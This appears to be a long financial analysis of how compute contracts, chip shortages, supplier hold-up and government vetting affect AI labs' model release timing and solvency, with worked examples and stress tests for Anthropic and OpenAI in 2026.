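OpenAI provided the most direct evidence that a shortage delayed access to a model. In February 2025 it launched GPT-4.5, then its largest model, to subscribers on its $200-a-month Pro plan. Sam Altman wrote on X that OpenAI had wanted to include the $20 Plus plan in the launch but was "out of GPUs". He said it would add tens of thousands of GPUs the following week and then extend the launch to Plus, which it did. The delay lasted only about a week and affected only some users. But the evidence for it is stronger than any for Mythos, because Altman named the cause in advance and the wider launch followed when he said it would.

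GPT-4.5 and Mythos were unusually large and expensive to run. A lab can often run a smaller model on the chips that ran its predecessor, because customers switch to the new model. A much larger model needs more computing for each answer, so the same chips can serve fewer people. If each answer took five times as much computing and customers asked for as many answers as before, the lab would need five times as many chips.

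SpaceXAI, by contrast, owned plenty of chips, but that did not guarantee it an early release. SpaceX was still training Grok 5, its next large model, on its own compute when it rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic. The chips it gave up were equivalent to about 44% of the compute SpaceXAI had at the end of 2025. If a shortage of chips had been the main thing delaying Grok 5, SpaceX would have had a strong reason to keep them. It may have decided that $1.25 billion a month in rent was worth a slower training run, but it could also have found the older chips in Colossus 1 hard to combine with the newer ones in Colossus 2.

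GPT-2 is a simpler example of a model released late for reasons other than compute. OpenAI announced it in 2019 but at first withheld the full version because people might use it to generate convincing fake text. About nine months later, OpenAI released the full model as a download that people could run on their own computers, so it did not need spare chips to serve them.

Governments have since become another cause of delay. *OpenAI staggers GPT-5.6 rollout for government vetting, eyes 2027 IPO* (Riley, 2026) reported on June 25 that OpenAI had staggered the launch so that American officials could vet the model. *OpenAI wins US clearance for a broad GPT-5.6 rollout* (Stan, 2026) reported on July 8 that about 20 vetted partners had access until the Commerce Department cleared a wider release. Most customers therefore waited roughly two weeks or more. A chip shortage is an unlikely reason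 for the wait, because OpenAI had offered to double its usage limits that spring, but the company could have used the time to prepare more capacity.

The Mythos dispute could easily recur with later models, because the same kind of launch can have very different causes. OpenAI began a phased launch of GPT-6 Astra in September, according to *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (Ruberry, 2026). A company might launch in phases because it is waiting for chips, wants to find faults before everyone has access, or has been asked to by a government, so phasing alone is not evidence of a shortage. Better evidence would be whether each phase began when OpenAI received new capacity, as happened with GPT-4.5, or when it finished a safety test.

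## Do fixed payments push labs to release sooner?

A large fixed bill gives a lab no direct reason to release a model sooner, because the lab owes the money whether or not it launches. Anthropic, for example, owes $70.7 billion in the year from September 30, 2026, an average of about $5.9 billion a month, and holding back a finished model for more safety work would not change that amount. The bill can still force an early launch if the lab does not have enough cash to wait. There is very little public evidence that this has happened at Anthropic or OpenAI.

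### A bill that is due either way

Suppose a lab has a model ready and is considering a three-month delay. Let P be its profit before compute bills if it releases now, and let F be its fixed compute bill. Waiting brings a benefit G, such as a lower risk of lawsuits or a serious accident, but reduces profit by L.

Release now: P − F

Release later: P + G − L − F

The lab should wait if G is greater than L. F appears in both lines, so the best choice is the same whether the bill is $1 billion or $18 billion. F is a sunk cost, meaning that no available choice can change it.

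But the type of contract does affect L. Suppose that each month the new model would earn $3.0 billion and use $1.2 billion of compute. A lab that rents by the hour doesn't pay for that compute while it waits, so it loses $1.8 billion for each month of delay. A lab with a fixed contract pays either way, so it loses the full $3.0 billion unless it finds another use for the chips.

Minimum-spend contracts may be more flexible than leases. Anthropic's minimum with Amazon covers the period to April 2036, so Anthropic could use less compute for a quarter and make up the difference later, unless the contract also sets minimums for shorter periods.

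### A three-month delay

*Anthropic’s IPO filing raises a costly question* (Sharma, 2026) suggests that before boards approve a launch, they should have their finance chief model a 90-day delay, including the computing bills that would continue during it. The table models such a delay for two imaginary labs with compute bills the size of Anthropic's. Each earns $5.0 billion a month from its existing models and would earn another $3.0 billion a month from the new one. Salaries and other costs come to $1.5 billion a month. The labs differ only in how much cash they have.

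| Over three months | Release now | Release after three months |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue from existing models | $15.0 billion | $15.0 billion |
| Revenue from the new model | $9.0 billion | Nothing |
| Fixed compute bill | −$17.7 billion | −$17.7 billion |
| Other costs | −$4.5 billion | −$4.5 billion |
| Change in cash | +$1.8 billion | −$7.2 billion |
| Cash left if the lab began with $200 billion | $201.8 billion | $192.8 billion |
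| Cash left if the lab began with $5 billion | $6.8 billion | $2.2 billion short |

The delay costs either lab $9.0 billion in revenue. The $17.7 billion compute bill is not part of that cost, because the lab pays it whether or not it delays. The richer lab can wait if it thinks the safety work is worth more than $9.0 billion. The poorer lab might agree, but it would run out of money early in the third month.

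If the poorer lab's compute bill were $5.0 billion a month instead of $5.9 billion, it could afford to wait and would have $0.5 billion left after the delay. The delay would still cost it $9.0 billion, the same as with the larger bill.

The poorer lab could also borrow the missing $2.2 billion. At 15% interest, about what investors wanted on CoreWeave's bonds in November, that would cost $330 million a year, much less than the lost revenue. A shortage of cash would therefore determine the release date only if lenders and investors refused to help or demanded much worse terms.

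Anthropic, with about $248 billion after its IPO, is much more like the richer lab. Mowshowitz notes that it also had positive cash flow of $3.9 billion in the first half of 2026. OpenAI is more exposed because its spending plans to 2030 depend on outside money.

### When financing rewards an early launch

Labs also need revenue to attract financing. Amodei told Dwarkesh Patel in February that a lab without revenue could not raise money or make compute deals, and so could not buy more compute the following year. The pressure is greatest when funding depends on meeting a target, as some of Google's money for Anthropic does. A lab just short of such a target has a reason to launch before the deadline, even if a few weeks of extra sales would otherwise matter little.

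A lab that is about to sell shares has to consider how investors will react to a delay. Suppose OpenAI wanted to raise $100 billion at the $1.25 trillion valuation it is seeking, and news of a delay lowered that valuation by 10%. OpenAI would have to sell 8.9% of the company instead of 8.0%, which would cost its existing owners about $10 billion.

Corporate finance theory gives another reason to worry about labs in financial trouble. Shareholders cannot lose more than their shares are worth, so the owners of a nearly bankrupt company bear only part of the loss when a gamble fails. Economists call this problem risk shifting. Suppose releasing a model now carries a 10% chance of an accident for which the lab would owe $100 billion in damages, and waiting would remove the risk but cost $5 billion in profit. A lab worth $1 trillion should wait, because its expected loss from the accident is $10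 billion. The owners of a lab worth $20 billion can lose at most $20 billion, so their expected loss is only $2 billion and they gain by releasing now.

A general theory predicts that large fixed payments make a lab more likely to release sooner, because it has to pay them before its shareholders get anything. OpenAI and Anthropic are both worth far too much for their recent launches to test this prediction.

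### Using the chips while a model waits

Fixed contracts can also make it easier for a lab to delay a release. In the example, the delay frees $3.6 billion of compute over three months. The lab can use this compute to test the new model or do other safety research without adding to its bill, whereas a lab that rents by the hour would have to pay for it.

The lab could also use the chips to serve more customers with its older models. If this earned one dollar for each dollar of compute, the cost of the delay would fall from $9.0 billion to $5.4 billion, and the poorer lab would finish with $1.4 billion instead of running out of money. A lab that rented chips by the hour would also lose $5.4 billion. Fixed payments therefore raise the cost of waiting only to the extent that the freed chips sit idle or do work worth less than the chips cost.

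A lab can sell more use of its older models only if customers want more than they are getting, as many of Anthropic's did in spring 2026. When demand is that strong, giving the chips to researchers means turning customers away. In a simplified example that Amodei gave Patel, a lab spends $100 billion a year on compute, half of which supports $150 billion of revenue. At that rate, moving $1 billion of compute from customers to safety research would cost the lab $3 billion in sales.

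Spare chips do not help much if safety work is short of people. Staff have to design the tests, interpret the results and fix the problems they find, and more compute does not always make this faster. When Anthropic announced a delay in November, it was also moving more than 100 staff to safety work, according to *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026).

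### What the labs say about commercial pressure

Amodei's best-known remark on the subject comes from the same February interview, when Patel was asking whether AI coding tools really make programmers more productive. Amodei said Anthropic was under "an incredible amount of commercial pressure" and that its safety work made this even harder. He was arguing that a company under so much pressure could not risk fooling itself about whether the tools help. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Anthropic was supposed to be a ‘safe’ alternative to OpenAI*, presented the remark as an admission that the company struggles to balance safety with profits. Amodei did not say that the pressure had changed any release date, or that it came from compute bills.

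Elsewhere, labs have mostly blamed their competitors. Quiroz-Gutierrez also quotes Amodei as saying that if Anthropic stayed on the sidelines, "we're just going to lose and stop existing as a company". Anthropic once promised to stop training models that passed a certain threshold unless it was certain they would be safe. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that it dropped this pledge, partly because an executive thought unilateral commitments made no sense while competitors were "blazing ahead". The heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind have suggested that no company can slow down alone without government involvement. A lab that owned all its chips would face the same pressure from rivals.

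In September, Amodei (2026) warned in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that commercial incentives could lead to a "race to the bottom". He proposed that labs slow down together, which would give them time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, reports that Sam Altman and Elon Musk responded favourably, and points out that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei made the proposal. The leading lab would lose less commercially if every lab slowed down than if it delayed alone.

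Anthropic's IPO filing describes pressures that could either speed up or delay a release. Kahn quotes its warning that it "must grow our customer base and expand revenue rapidly" to meet its compute commitments. Sharma reports that Anthropic also told investors its safety assessments might lead it to delay a release, restrict access or keep a model from general use. Neither statement links the compute bill to a release date.

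Under Anthropic's policy, the chief executive and another officer usually make the final decision on whether a risk assessment is good enough to allow a launch. The chief executive is also responsible for the company's revenue, and Sharma asks whether the safeguards would survive the financial pressure of a delay. Mowshowitz thought the filing understated Anthropic's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. A company trying to sell shares has an obvious reason to understate this. He also took the filing to mean that Anthropic would slow down only if the whole industry did.

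### Anthropic's delay in November

About a month later, Anthropic also announced that it had delayed its next model's pre-training, the stage in which a model first learns from huge quantities of data, by at least six weeks, from November to January. It wanted more time for security improvements, according to a TechCrunch report quoted in Slashdot's *Anthropic Delays Its Next AI Model As Amodei Calls For Laws* (2026). Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, also describes a training delay. But Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, writes that Anthropic had paused the general release of new advanced models. These may be two separate steps.

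Anthropic delayed the model even though it owes about $8 billion over an average six weeks and its total commitments had grown roughly eightfold since the end of 2025. This counts against the simplest version of the argument, that a large enough bill forces a lab to hurry. However, Anthropic's cash had also grown enormously, so its decision is weak evidence of what a lab short of money would do. Postponing training is also cheaper at first than holding back a finished model, because the new model would not have earned anything for months and the chips meant for training it can do other work in the meantime.

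Investors do not seem to have punished the delay. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic's shares jumped on the news, although Morningstar had earlier told investors to watch whether stronger safeguards could slow releases. One rise in the price of a newly listed share is weak evidence that investors accept delays, and they may have liked something else in the announcement, such as Amodei's call for laws that would also slow Anthropic's rivals.

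Outside shareholders would have struggled to overrule the decision anyway. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the founders' company holds 50.1% of the votes on most shareholder matters, and an independent trust can choose most of the board. As a public benefit corporation, Anthropic also has a legal duty to balance its shareholders' financial interests with the interests of the people its conduct affects. A low share price could still pressure the company.

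In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, the essay announcing the delay, Amodei (2026) wrote that Anthropic had "at many points" given up revenue or much of its commercial lead for the sake of its mission. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) replied that Anthropic sometimes makes such sacrifices and sometimes does not, and that circumstances sometimes leave it no choice. Nolan notes that the announcement came amid growing criticism from the AI safety community, so Anthropic may also have wanted to repair its reputation.

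A better test would be whether a lab that needed to raise money soon would hold back a finished model that could be earning revenue. Anthropic held back Mythos in April, but a chip shortage may have been part of the reason. OpenAI depends more on new investment, but it has not published enough about its finances or launch plans for outsiders to tell whether one affects the other.

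## What does a lab risk by renting from its competitors?

Anthropic rents compute from Amazon, Google, Microsoft and SpaceX, all of which also develop AI models. These suppliers could raise their prices once Anthropic depended on their chips, take the chips back for their own models, or learn about Anthropic's plans from its orders. A lab that loses chips at short notice has to cut its research or limit how much customers can use its models.

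### How hold-up works

When a customer has adapted to one supplier, leaving becomes expensive, so the supplier can demand better terms. Economists call this the hold-up problem. Suppose a lab needs chips for another n months, a different supplier would charge q a month, and moving would cost S in engineering and lost sales. The lab should stay as long as its current supplier charges no more than

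q + S/n

If a competing supplier charges $100 million a month and switching would cost the lab $300 million, spread over 12 months, the current supplier can charge up to $125 million a month, 25% more than its competitor.

The customer can also hold up the supplier. If the lab left and the supplier needed two months to find a new tenant at the same price, the supplier would lose $200 million in rent, so the lab could demand a discount of up to about $17 million a month. A fixed-price contract prevents both kinds of hold-up until it expires or one side can cancel.

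How hard it is to switch providers depends partly on the chips. SpaceX rents out Nvidia GPUs, which many other companies also offer, so Anthropic could run the same software elsewhere with few changes. Software tuned for Amazon's Trainium needs much more work before it runs well on another chip. Sales can also tie a lab to a cloud company. Cloud marketplaces brought in nearly half of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026, and some customers who buy through them might not follow Claude to a different cloud.

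Moving stored data is cheap but can take a long time. At 5 cents a gigabyte, copying 100 million gigabytes out of a cloud would cost $5 million. The transfer would take about 93 days over a single 100-gigabit-per-second connection, although a large lab would probably use several at once. Reliable public estimates of the full cost of moving are hard to find, and the $300 million in the example does not describe any real lab.

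### Anthropic's agreements with SpaceX

Anthropic is most exposed to hold-up by SpaceX, because either company can cancel at short notice. The agreements have also grown quickly. In May, Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026) reported the original terms from SpaceX's IPO filing. By late September, Reuters had seen filing documents that gave a maximum of $84.5 billion, according to IT之家's *Anthropic与SpaceX签署最高845亿美元算力协议，可提前90天发通知解除* (2026). A month later, Anthropic's public S-1 gave a maximum of $120.5 billion.

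The table compares the terms in the two companies' filings. Cape Fear Advisors calculated the June total and the exit dates.

| | SpaceX's prospectus, June 2026 | Anthropic's S-1, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Rent at full capacity | $1.25 billion a month | About $3.1 billion a month |
| Total if the agreements run their full term | $43.75–46.25 billion | Up to $120.5 billion |
| Initial fixed period | Three months | To January 2027 for one agreement and March 2027 for the other |
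| Earliest exit, after 90 days' notice | Early November 2026 | Early April and the end of May 2027 |

Anthropic expects to have all the capacity in December. If either company gave notice as soon as it could, Anthropic would pay roughly $12 billion to $19 billion from December until the agreements ended, depending on how the capacity is divided between them. Its firm commitment over that period is therefore at most about a sixth of the $120.5 billion.

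SpaceX asked for the short notice period. Elon Musk wrote that "we might need the compute back at some point", according to Stocktwits' *Elon Musk Says Anthropic-SpaceX Deal Is Short-Term*. Parameter also quotes him promising Anthropic "a reasonable off-ramp", and Begeek's *Elon Musk change de ton face à Anthropic* (2026) reports that he said he would not sabotage the company. Anthropic could not easily enforce these promises. The longer fixed periods in the October terms protect it much better, but only until spring.

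In November the venture capitalist Chamath Palihapitiya said SpaceX could use the exit clause against Anthropic. If data-centre capacity became scarce, SpaceX could cancel the agreements and offer the same chips at two or three times the price, and Anthropic would have almost no choice but to accept. According to IT之家's *马斯克回应SpaceX与Anthropic算力协议* (2026), he expected a shortage because newly elected Democratic governors might end tax breaks for data centres and slow construction. The governor-elect of Texas, Gina Hinojosa, had called for a pause on approving new data centres.

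Anthropic probably could not pay double for long. It earned an average of $1.72 for each dollar it spent on compute in the third quarter, so at twice the price most of SpaceX's chips would cost more than they brought in. It might still pay for a few months to keep customers while it looked for other chips. SpaceX would also risk losing Google and Reflection AI, which have similar exit clauses and might expect the same treatment.

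Musk replied that the clause also puts SpaceX at risk, because SpaceX would earn less if compute became cheap and plentiful. By late November that looked like the more immediate risk, since SpaceX had reportedly cut the rent on its Blackwell chips by nearly 30%. If Anthropic could get a similar cut on its whole bill by threatening to leave, it would save about $900 million a month.

### What each company would lose

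SpaceX probably accounted for about half of Anthropic's compute spending in the third quarter. It supplied a smaller share of Anthropic's chips, because it charges more than the other suppliers. If Anthropic lost that capacity, it could not replace it in 90 days, since even an order for tens of thousands of GPUs takes about half a year. It would have to rent whatever was available, and might have to bring back the usage limits of spring 2026.

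This risk should shrink during 2027, when Anthropic is due to receive several gigawatts from other suppliers. If those deliveries are late, SpaceX will be in a stronger position when the fixed periods end.

SpaceX also has a lot to lose. If Anthropic is the unnamed customer in SpaceX's quarterly reports, it provided 19.5% of SpaceX's revenue in the second quarter and 34.5% in the third. At the full rate, Anthropic would pay $9.3 billion a quarter, or about 43% of SpaceX's revenue if Google also paid its full rent and SpaceX's other business stayed at its third-quarter level.

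SpaceX told the SEC in June that it did not depend on these agreements and that the capacity "would easily be redeployed to other customers" or used for its own models. But SpaceX was trying to show that it did not have to file the contracts, and US rules require a company to file those on which its business is "substantially dependent". Cape Fear Advisors, in *SpaceX, Adding It Up*, notes that even the original agreement was worth about $15 billion a year, compared with SpaceX's total 2025 revenue of $18.7 billion.

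SpaceX's claim was reasonable in June, when Google agreed to pay it even more per chip than Anthropic did. It is less convincing now that some suppliers have unsold servers. If SpaceX needed two months to find new customers and then charged them 30% less, it would lose $6.2 billion while the chips were idle and about $930 million a month after that. Google can also leave on 90 days' notice from 2027, although Musk says Google wants more capacity (Kowalski, 2026, *Musk Says Google Wants More SpaceX Compute*). In a surplus, SpaceX could lose its two largest compute customers within months of each other.

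### Why would a rival rent out its chips?

A company with its own AI models gains by renting to a rival if

R > V + H

R is the rent, V is what the company could earn by using the chips itself, and H is the profit it loses by strengthening its rival. H is small if the rival could easily get chips elsewhere.

V was probably low for SpaceX's Colossus 1 data centre. *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026) describes a Bloomberg report that SpaceX had trouble using the site for its Grok models because data took too long to travel between it and two other campuses more than ten miles away. The site also had an ageing network and a mixture of chip generations. H was probably low too, because Grok had far fewer users than its main competitors and so had less business to lose to Claude.

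SpaceX also needed the income. Parameter reports that SpaceX's AI division lost nearly $2.5 billion in the first quarter of 2026 on revenue of $818 million. Anthropic's original rent was $3.75 billion a quarter.

SpaceX's IPO filing described the deal more positively, as a way to earn money from unused capacity. It also said the company had "sufficient capacity" for its own models, according to WIRED's *SpaceX IPO Filing Reveals Anthropic Is Paying $15 Billion a Year*. Musk has since reportedly renamed his AI engineers' group chat "Sell Compute Because We Can't Compete", according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Reportedly Renamed SpaceX AI Engineers' Group Chat* (2026).

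Musk also told an investment conference in November that SpaceX was getting $50 billion of annual revenue from a $35 billion investment, IT之家 reports. The revenue figure matches the combined rent from Anthropic, Google and Reflection AI at full capacity. About three-quarters of that rent comes from Anthropic. If the investment figure is also right, SpaceX would recover its money in less than a year, before running costs. SpaceX's own models would have to be very successful to earn as much from the same chips.

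Anthropic seems more likely to lose the chips it rents at Colossus 2 than those at Colossus 1, because SpaceX trains its own models at Colossus 2 and would want that capacity back first if Grok became more competitive.

### Renting from Amazon, Google and Microsoft

Anthropic's contracts with the three large cloud companies run for years, which gives it more protection from a sudden loss of capacity. But in its S-1, Anthropic warns that these suppliers could "prioritize their own compute needs". They could also "gain insight" into its business and need for compute, which "could inform their competitive strategies" (quoted in Forlini). For example, a large order for training chips could give a supplier some idea of when Anthropic plans to train its next model. Companies include such warnings partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, so the warnings are not evidence that either problem has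 occurred.

Google's behaviour in 2026 is some evidence against the first warning. When it ran short of compute for Gemini, it rented chips from SpaceX at a high price and kept supplying Anthropic, though its contracts may have left it little choice. If a supplier failed to deliver, Anthropic might be able to end the contract, but it would still have to find the chips elsewhere.

The evidence that cloud companies learn about the labs' businesses is stronger. In January 2024 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) ordered Microsoft, OpenAI, Amazon, Google and Anthropic to provide information about their partnerships. The resulting FTC staff report, *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025), says that at least one cloud company could see its partner's customer numbers and weekly revenue trends, and that at least one contract required the lab to share financial information.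 It also quotes a document that called a partnership a "multi-year crystal ball" into future AI infrastructure needs.

At least one cloud company had access to the outputs of its partner lab's models and planned to train its own models on them. One company saw its partnership with a lab as a "bridge" until its own model became competitive. Amazon and Anthropic work together on future Trainium chips, which should help Claude run more efficiently on Trainium but could also make it more expensive for Anthropic to leave Amazon.

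The FTC staff also found that at least one partnership had a clause barring the lab from releasing a new model through its own service before launching it on its partner's cloud. If the lab was ready in March but the cloud version would not work until April, customers would have to wait until April. The report does not name the partnership or show that the clause ever delayed a model.

The cloud companies had some protection if a lab could not pay. One wrote that if its partner could not pay, it could resell the capacity or use it internally. This option makes a supplier more willing to build for a lab, but also gives it less reason to make concessions when the lab is in trouble.

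The FTC report is limited evidence about today's contracts because most of its information dates from before October 2024, and the companies have since renegotiated many of their agreements. The staff did not conclude that anyone had broken the law. Two of the five commissioners, Andrew Ferguson and Melissa Holyoak, dissented from part of the report (Ferguson, 2025, *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*). In March 2025, Britain's Competition and Markets Authority decided that Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI did not qualify for a merger investigation.

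### The cost of independence

A lab can protect itself by making sure it can survive losing any one supplier. Suppose it gets a quarter of its compute from each of four companies. If one leaves, the lab can stop its least valuable experiments and keep serving customers. If it had only one supplier, losing that supplier would force it to shut down, so the supplier could demand a much higher price.

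Using several kinds of chip, as Anthropic does, also keeps a lab from depending on one chip designer. But the lab has to pay for the extra engineering, and the protection is much weaker in a shortage, when other suppliers have no chips to spare.

Anthropic's long contracts with several clouds protect it from losing capacity, but they also weaken its threat to leave. The minimums it must pay Google, Amazon and Microsoft total about $34 billion a year on average. If Amazon's service got worse, Anthropic could move some work to Google, but it would still owe Amazon the full minimum unless the problem amounted to a breach of contract.

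Through Anthropic Direct, Anthropic is trying to depend less on its competitors' data centres. Outside partners find the land and power and manage the buildings, and Anthropic leases the compute from them. Forlini reports that Anthropic expects the programme to make up "a growing share" of its compute investments and to bring "long-term economic advantages".

Under the programme, Anthropic will still depend partly on Google, which designs the TPUs Anthropic is leasing and could favour itself when it allocates future chips. But Google would find it much harder to take back TPUs that another company owns and has leased to Anthropic for five years. In exchange, Anthropic has to pay the full rent even if it needs less compute than it expects. Its arrangement with SpaceX offers little security but costs little to leave.

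### How OpenAI reduced its reliance on Microsoft

OpenAI began with much less choice than Anthropic has now. Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019 and became its exclusive cloud provider. It also built a supercomputer only for OpenAI, so both companies had something to lose if the partnership ended. By October 2024, OpenAI's leaders were saying that Microsoft was too slow to supply servers, according to a report in The Information that the FTC staff cite. Cape Fear Advisors note that about 81% of OpenAI's cost of revenue, the direct cost of providing its products, still went to Microsoft in 2025.

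OpenAI had already made deals with Amazon and Google before it renegotiated with Microsoft in April 2026 (Foley, 2026, *Microsoft, OpenAI Amend Their Agreement Again*). The new agreement mattered mainly for where OpenAI could sell its models. The table draws on OpenAI's *NEXT PHASE OF MICROSOFT PARTNERSHIP*, Bloomberg's *OpenAI Breaks Free From Exclusive AI Pact With Microsoft* (2026) and Ars Technica's *OpenAI ends its exclusive partnership with Microsoft* (2026).

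| | Before April 2026 | After April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Sales through cloud companies | Microsoft had exclusive rights | OpenAI can sell all its products through any cloud |
| Microsoft's licence to OpenAI's technology | Exclusive | Non-exclusive, until 2032 |
| Microsoft's payments to OpenAI | A share of revenue from the OpenAI products it resold | None |
| OpenAI's payments to Microsoft | 20% of revenue | Still 20% |

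OpenAI gained access to customers on rival clouds but gave up its share of Microsoft's sales. Microsoft also kept some influence over launches, because OpenAI's products will still appear first on Microsoft's cloud, Azure, unless Microsoft cannot and chooses not to provide the necessary capabilities. This exception should make it harder for Microsoft to delay a launch, although the companies could disagree about when it applies.

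Microsoft now accounts for about a third of the $730.4 billion in signed compute contracts that AIStockWire counts for OpenAI. Nearly half of the total is with Oracle, CoreWeave and Cerebras, which do not compete with OpenAI to build frontier models. They have less reason than Microsoft to keep chips for themselves or to study OpenAI's plans. But a supplier that is not a competitor can still raise its prices, and OpenAI has promised about $300 billion to Oracle alone. Oracle would probably find it as hard to leave the deal as OpenAI would, because few other customers could fill the data centres it is building for OpenAI.

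## What happens if revenue falls short of the commitments?

OpenAI and Anthropic owe their suppliers fixed sums for years, while many of their customers can leave at short notice. *Anthropic is on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Anthropic is trying to narrow this gap by offering businesses lower prices if they sign multi-year contracts with minimum payments they cannot cancel. But on September 30, 2026, Anthropic had $13.8 billion of future revenue under contract, enough to cover only about ten weeks of what it owes over the following year.

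According to EconoTimes, Amodei said at the DealBook Summit in December 2025 that Anthropic planned for growth near the 10th percentile of what it thought possible, so that it could still pay its bills if demand was lower than expected. Anthropic's commitments were about $105 billion at the end of that month and have since grown to $900.9 billion. Outsiders cannot tell whether the newer contracts meet the same standard.

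### A stress test for Anthropic

If Anthropic's revenue stayed at its third-quarter level, it would not cover even the company's committed compute payments. According to its IPO filing, Anthropic owes $70.7 billion in the year from September 30, 2026, while four quarters of revenue at that level would bring in $67.8 billion. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* puts Anthropic's third-quarter spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion, or close to $40 billion a year, so the committed payments are almost 80% higher than its current spending rate.

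The table shows how long Anthropic's money would last in three cases, using these assumptions:

- Revenue moves immediately to the new level, measured against the third quarter's annual rate, and stays there.
- Anthropic starts with $248 billion, the cash it held in June plus its IPO proceeds. Nolan gives a higher figure of $146.6 billion for September, before the IPO, but that includes a credit line that Anthropic would have to repay.
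- The committed payments are its whole compute bill. They average $117 billion a year from October 2027 to the end of 2030.
- Other costs stay at $18 billion a year. This is what remains of third-quarter costs after subtracting compute, stock-based pay and charitable donations.
- Anthropic raises no more money, earns no interest, pays no tax and cancels nothing.

| | Revenue falls by a quarter | Revenue is flat | Revenue doubles |
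|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue in the first year | $50.9 billion | $67.8 billion | $135.6 billion |
| Committed payments | −$70.7 billion | −$70.7 billion | −$70.7 billion |
| Other costs | −$18.2 billion | −$18.2 billion | −$18.2 billion |
| Change in cash | −$38.0 billion | −$21.1 billion | +$46.7 billion |
| Cash on September 30, 2027 | $210 billion | $227 billion | $295 billion |
| Change in cash per year after that | −$84.5 billion | −$67.6 billion | About zero |
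| Cash at the end of 2030 | None; runs out in March 2030 | $7 billion | About $295 billion |

Anthropic would easily get through the first year in all three cases. The danger comes later, when most of the new capacity arrives and Anthropic has to start paying rent on it. From late 2027, it needs about $135 billion of revenue a year to break even, twice its third-quarter rate.

A 25% fall from third-quarter revenue would be a severe shock, because revenue has grown since then. Sacra estimates that revenue was running at $80 billion a year at the end of October, so it would have to drop by 36% to reach the level in the table. If it stayed at $80 billion, Anthropic would lose only $9 billion in the first year and have about $59 billion left at the end of 2030.

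The test may be too optimistic about later years. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026), the stated total excludes another $150 billion to $175 billion of estimated compute payments. This is probably an updated figure for the TPU capacity due between 2028 and 2031. If revenue stayed flat and Anthropic took all that capacity, paying for it evenly over the four years, its cash would run out around the end of 2029. In practice, if its sales stopped growing, Anthropic would try to cancel some of its orders long before then.

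### How exposed is OpenAI?

OpenAI has not published a schedule of what it owes, so outsiders cannot run the same test. Press reports suggest that it has less room for error. Landymore (2026), in *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth*, relays a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI's annualised revenue was $50 billion at the end of November, about the same as two months earlier and 20% below its target. The company also had an operating loss of $13.5 billion in the third quarter.

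The annualised figure is partly a forecast. OpenAI adds its income from current subscriptions to a projection of a year's income from usage, based on recent data.

Huxiu's *OpenAI被困在增长里* (2026) cites reports that OpenAI will use up $45 billion of cash in 2026, 80% more than it expected in January, and another $40 billion in 2027. The overrun is therefore about $20 billion, the same amount OpenAI is now trying to raise from investors. It cut that target from $30 billion and had found only about $11 billion by November 6.

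In October, OpenAI reportedly expected annualised revenue of at least $70 billion by the end of the year. If revenue stays at $50 billion throughout 2027, OpenAI will earn at least $20 billion less that year than at the expected rate. Without spending cuts, this could raise its 2027 cash use from the forecast $40 billion to as much as $60 billion, although the forecast may already allow for some of the shortfall.

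Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut*, links the slowdown to GPT-6.2, OpenAI's newest model, as do the Journal's sources. But the model came out on November 17, so it cannot explain most of a two-month stall. Competition from Anthropic and Google may matter more. OpenAI says its advertising business is growing fast, but Huxiu puts advertising revenue at $3 billion a year, only about 6% of OpenAI's total.

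OpenAI does not seem close to running out of money. If it received all of the $122 billion from its March funding round in cash, that would cover the $85 billion it is expected to use in 2026 and 2027 and leave $37 billion. The harder period begins in 2028. In July, OpenAI projected that it would use $278 billion of cash between 2026 and 2030. About $193 billion of that, or $64 billion a year, would come in the last three years, and investors or lenders would have to supply most of it. The projection also assumes revenue of $350 billion in 2030, which would require growth of roughly 70% a year from $50 billion.

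### Who bears the loss?

A lab short of money would probably slow its expansion or sublet chips first, then ask its suppliers for help, and default only if those steps failed. The table shows where the losses would mainly fall.

| Response | Lab | Cloud company | Chip-vehicle lenders | Guarantor | Landlord |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slower expansion | Rent on buildings without chips | Fewer new orders | No direct loss | No direct loss | Money spent on sites the lab never leases |
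| Resale of capacity | Gap between its rent and the resale price | Lower prices for its own spare chips | None while the lab pays | None while the lab pays | None while the lab pays |
| Renegotiation | Longer commitments, or shares given to suppliers | Lower or later payments | Later repayment, if they agree | Liable for longer | Lower or later rent |
| Supplier support | Interest, or a smaller stake for existing owners | More money at risk in the lab | Safer for a time | More money at risk in the lab | Safer for a time |
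| Default | Shareholders may lose everything | Unpaid bills, idle chips and its shares in the lab | Losses for B lenders first | Shortfall on the debt it backs | Rent that no guarantor covers |

The compute Anthropic rents from SpaceX is its most expensive and the easiest to give up. Cancelling the contracts from spring 2027 would save about $37 billion a year until 2029, when they would otherwise end. If the payments in the stress test include all of that rent, cancelling would remove more than half of the annual shortfall in the flat case. SpaceX would have to find new tenants, perhaps at a much lower price.

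Subletting would mostly affect research. Kahn reports that in the first half of 2026 Anthropic spent $2.4 billion on serving customers and $9.7 billion on compute and infrastructure for research and development. It could sublet many chips without turning customers away, though its later models would be worse. If it sublet $20 billion of capacity at 70% of what it pays, it would recover $14 billion and lose $6 billion.

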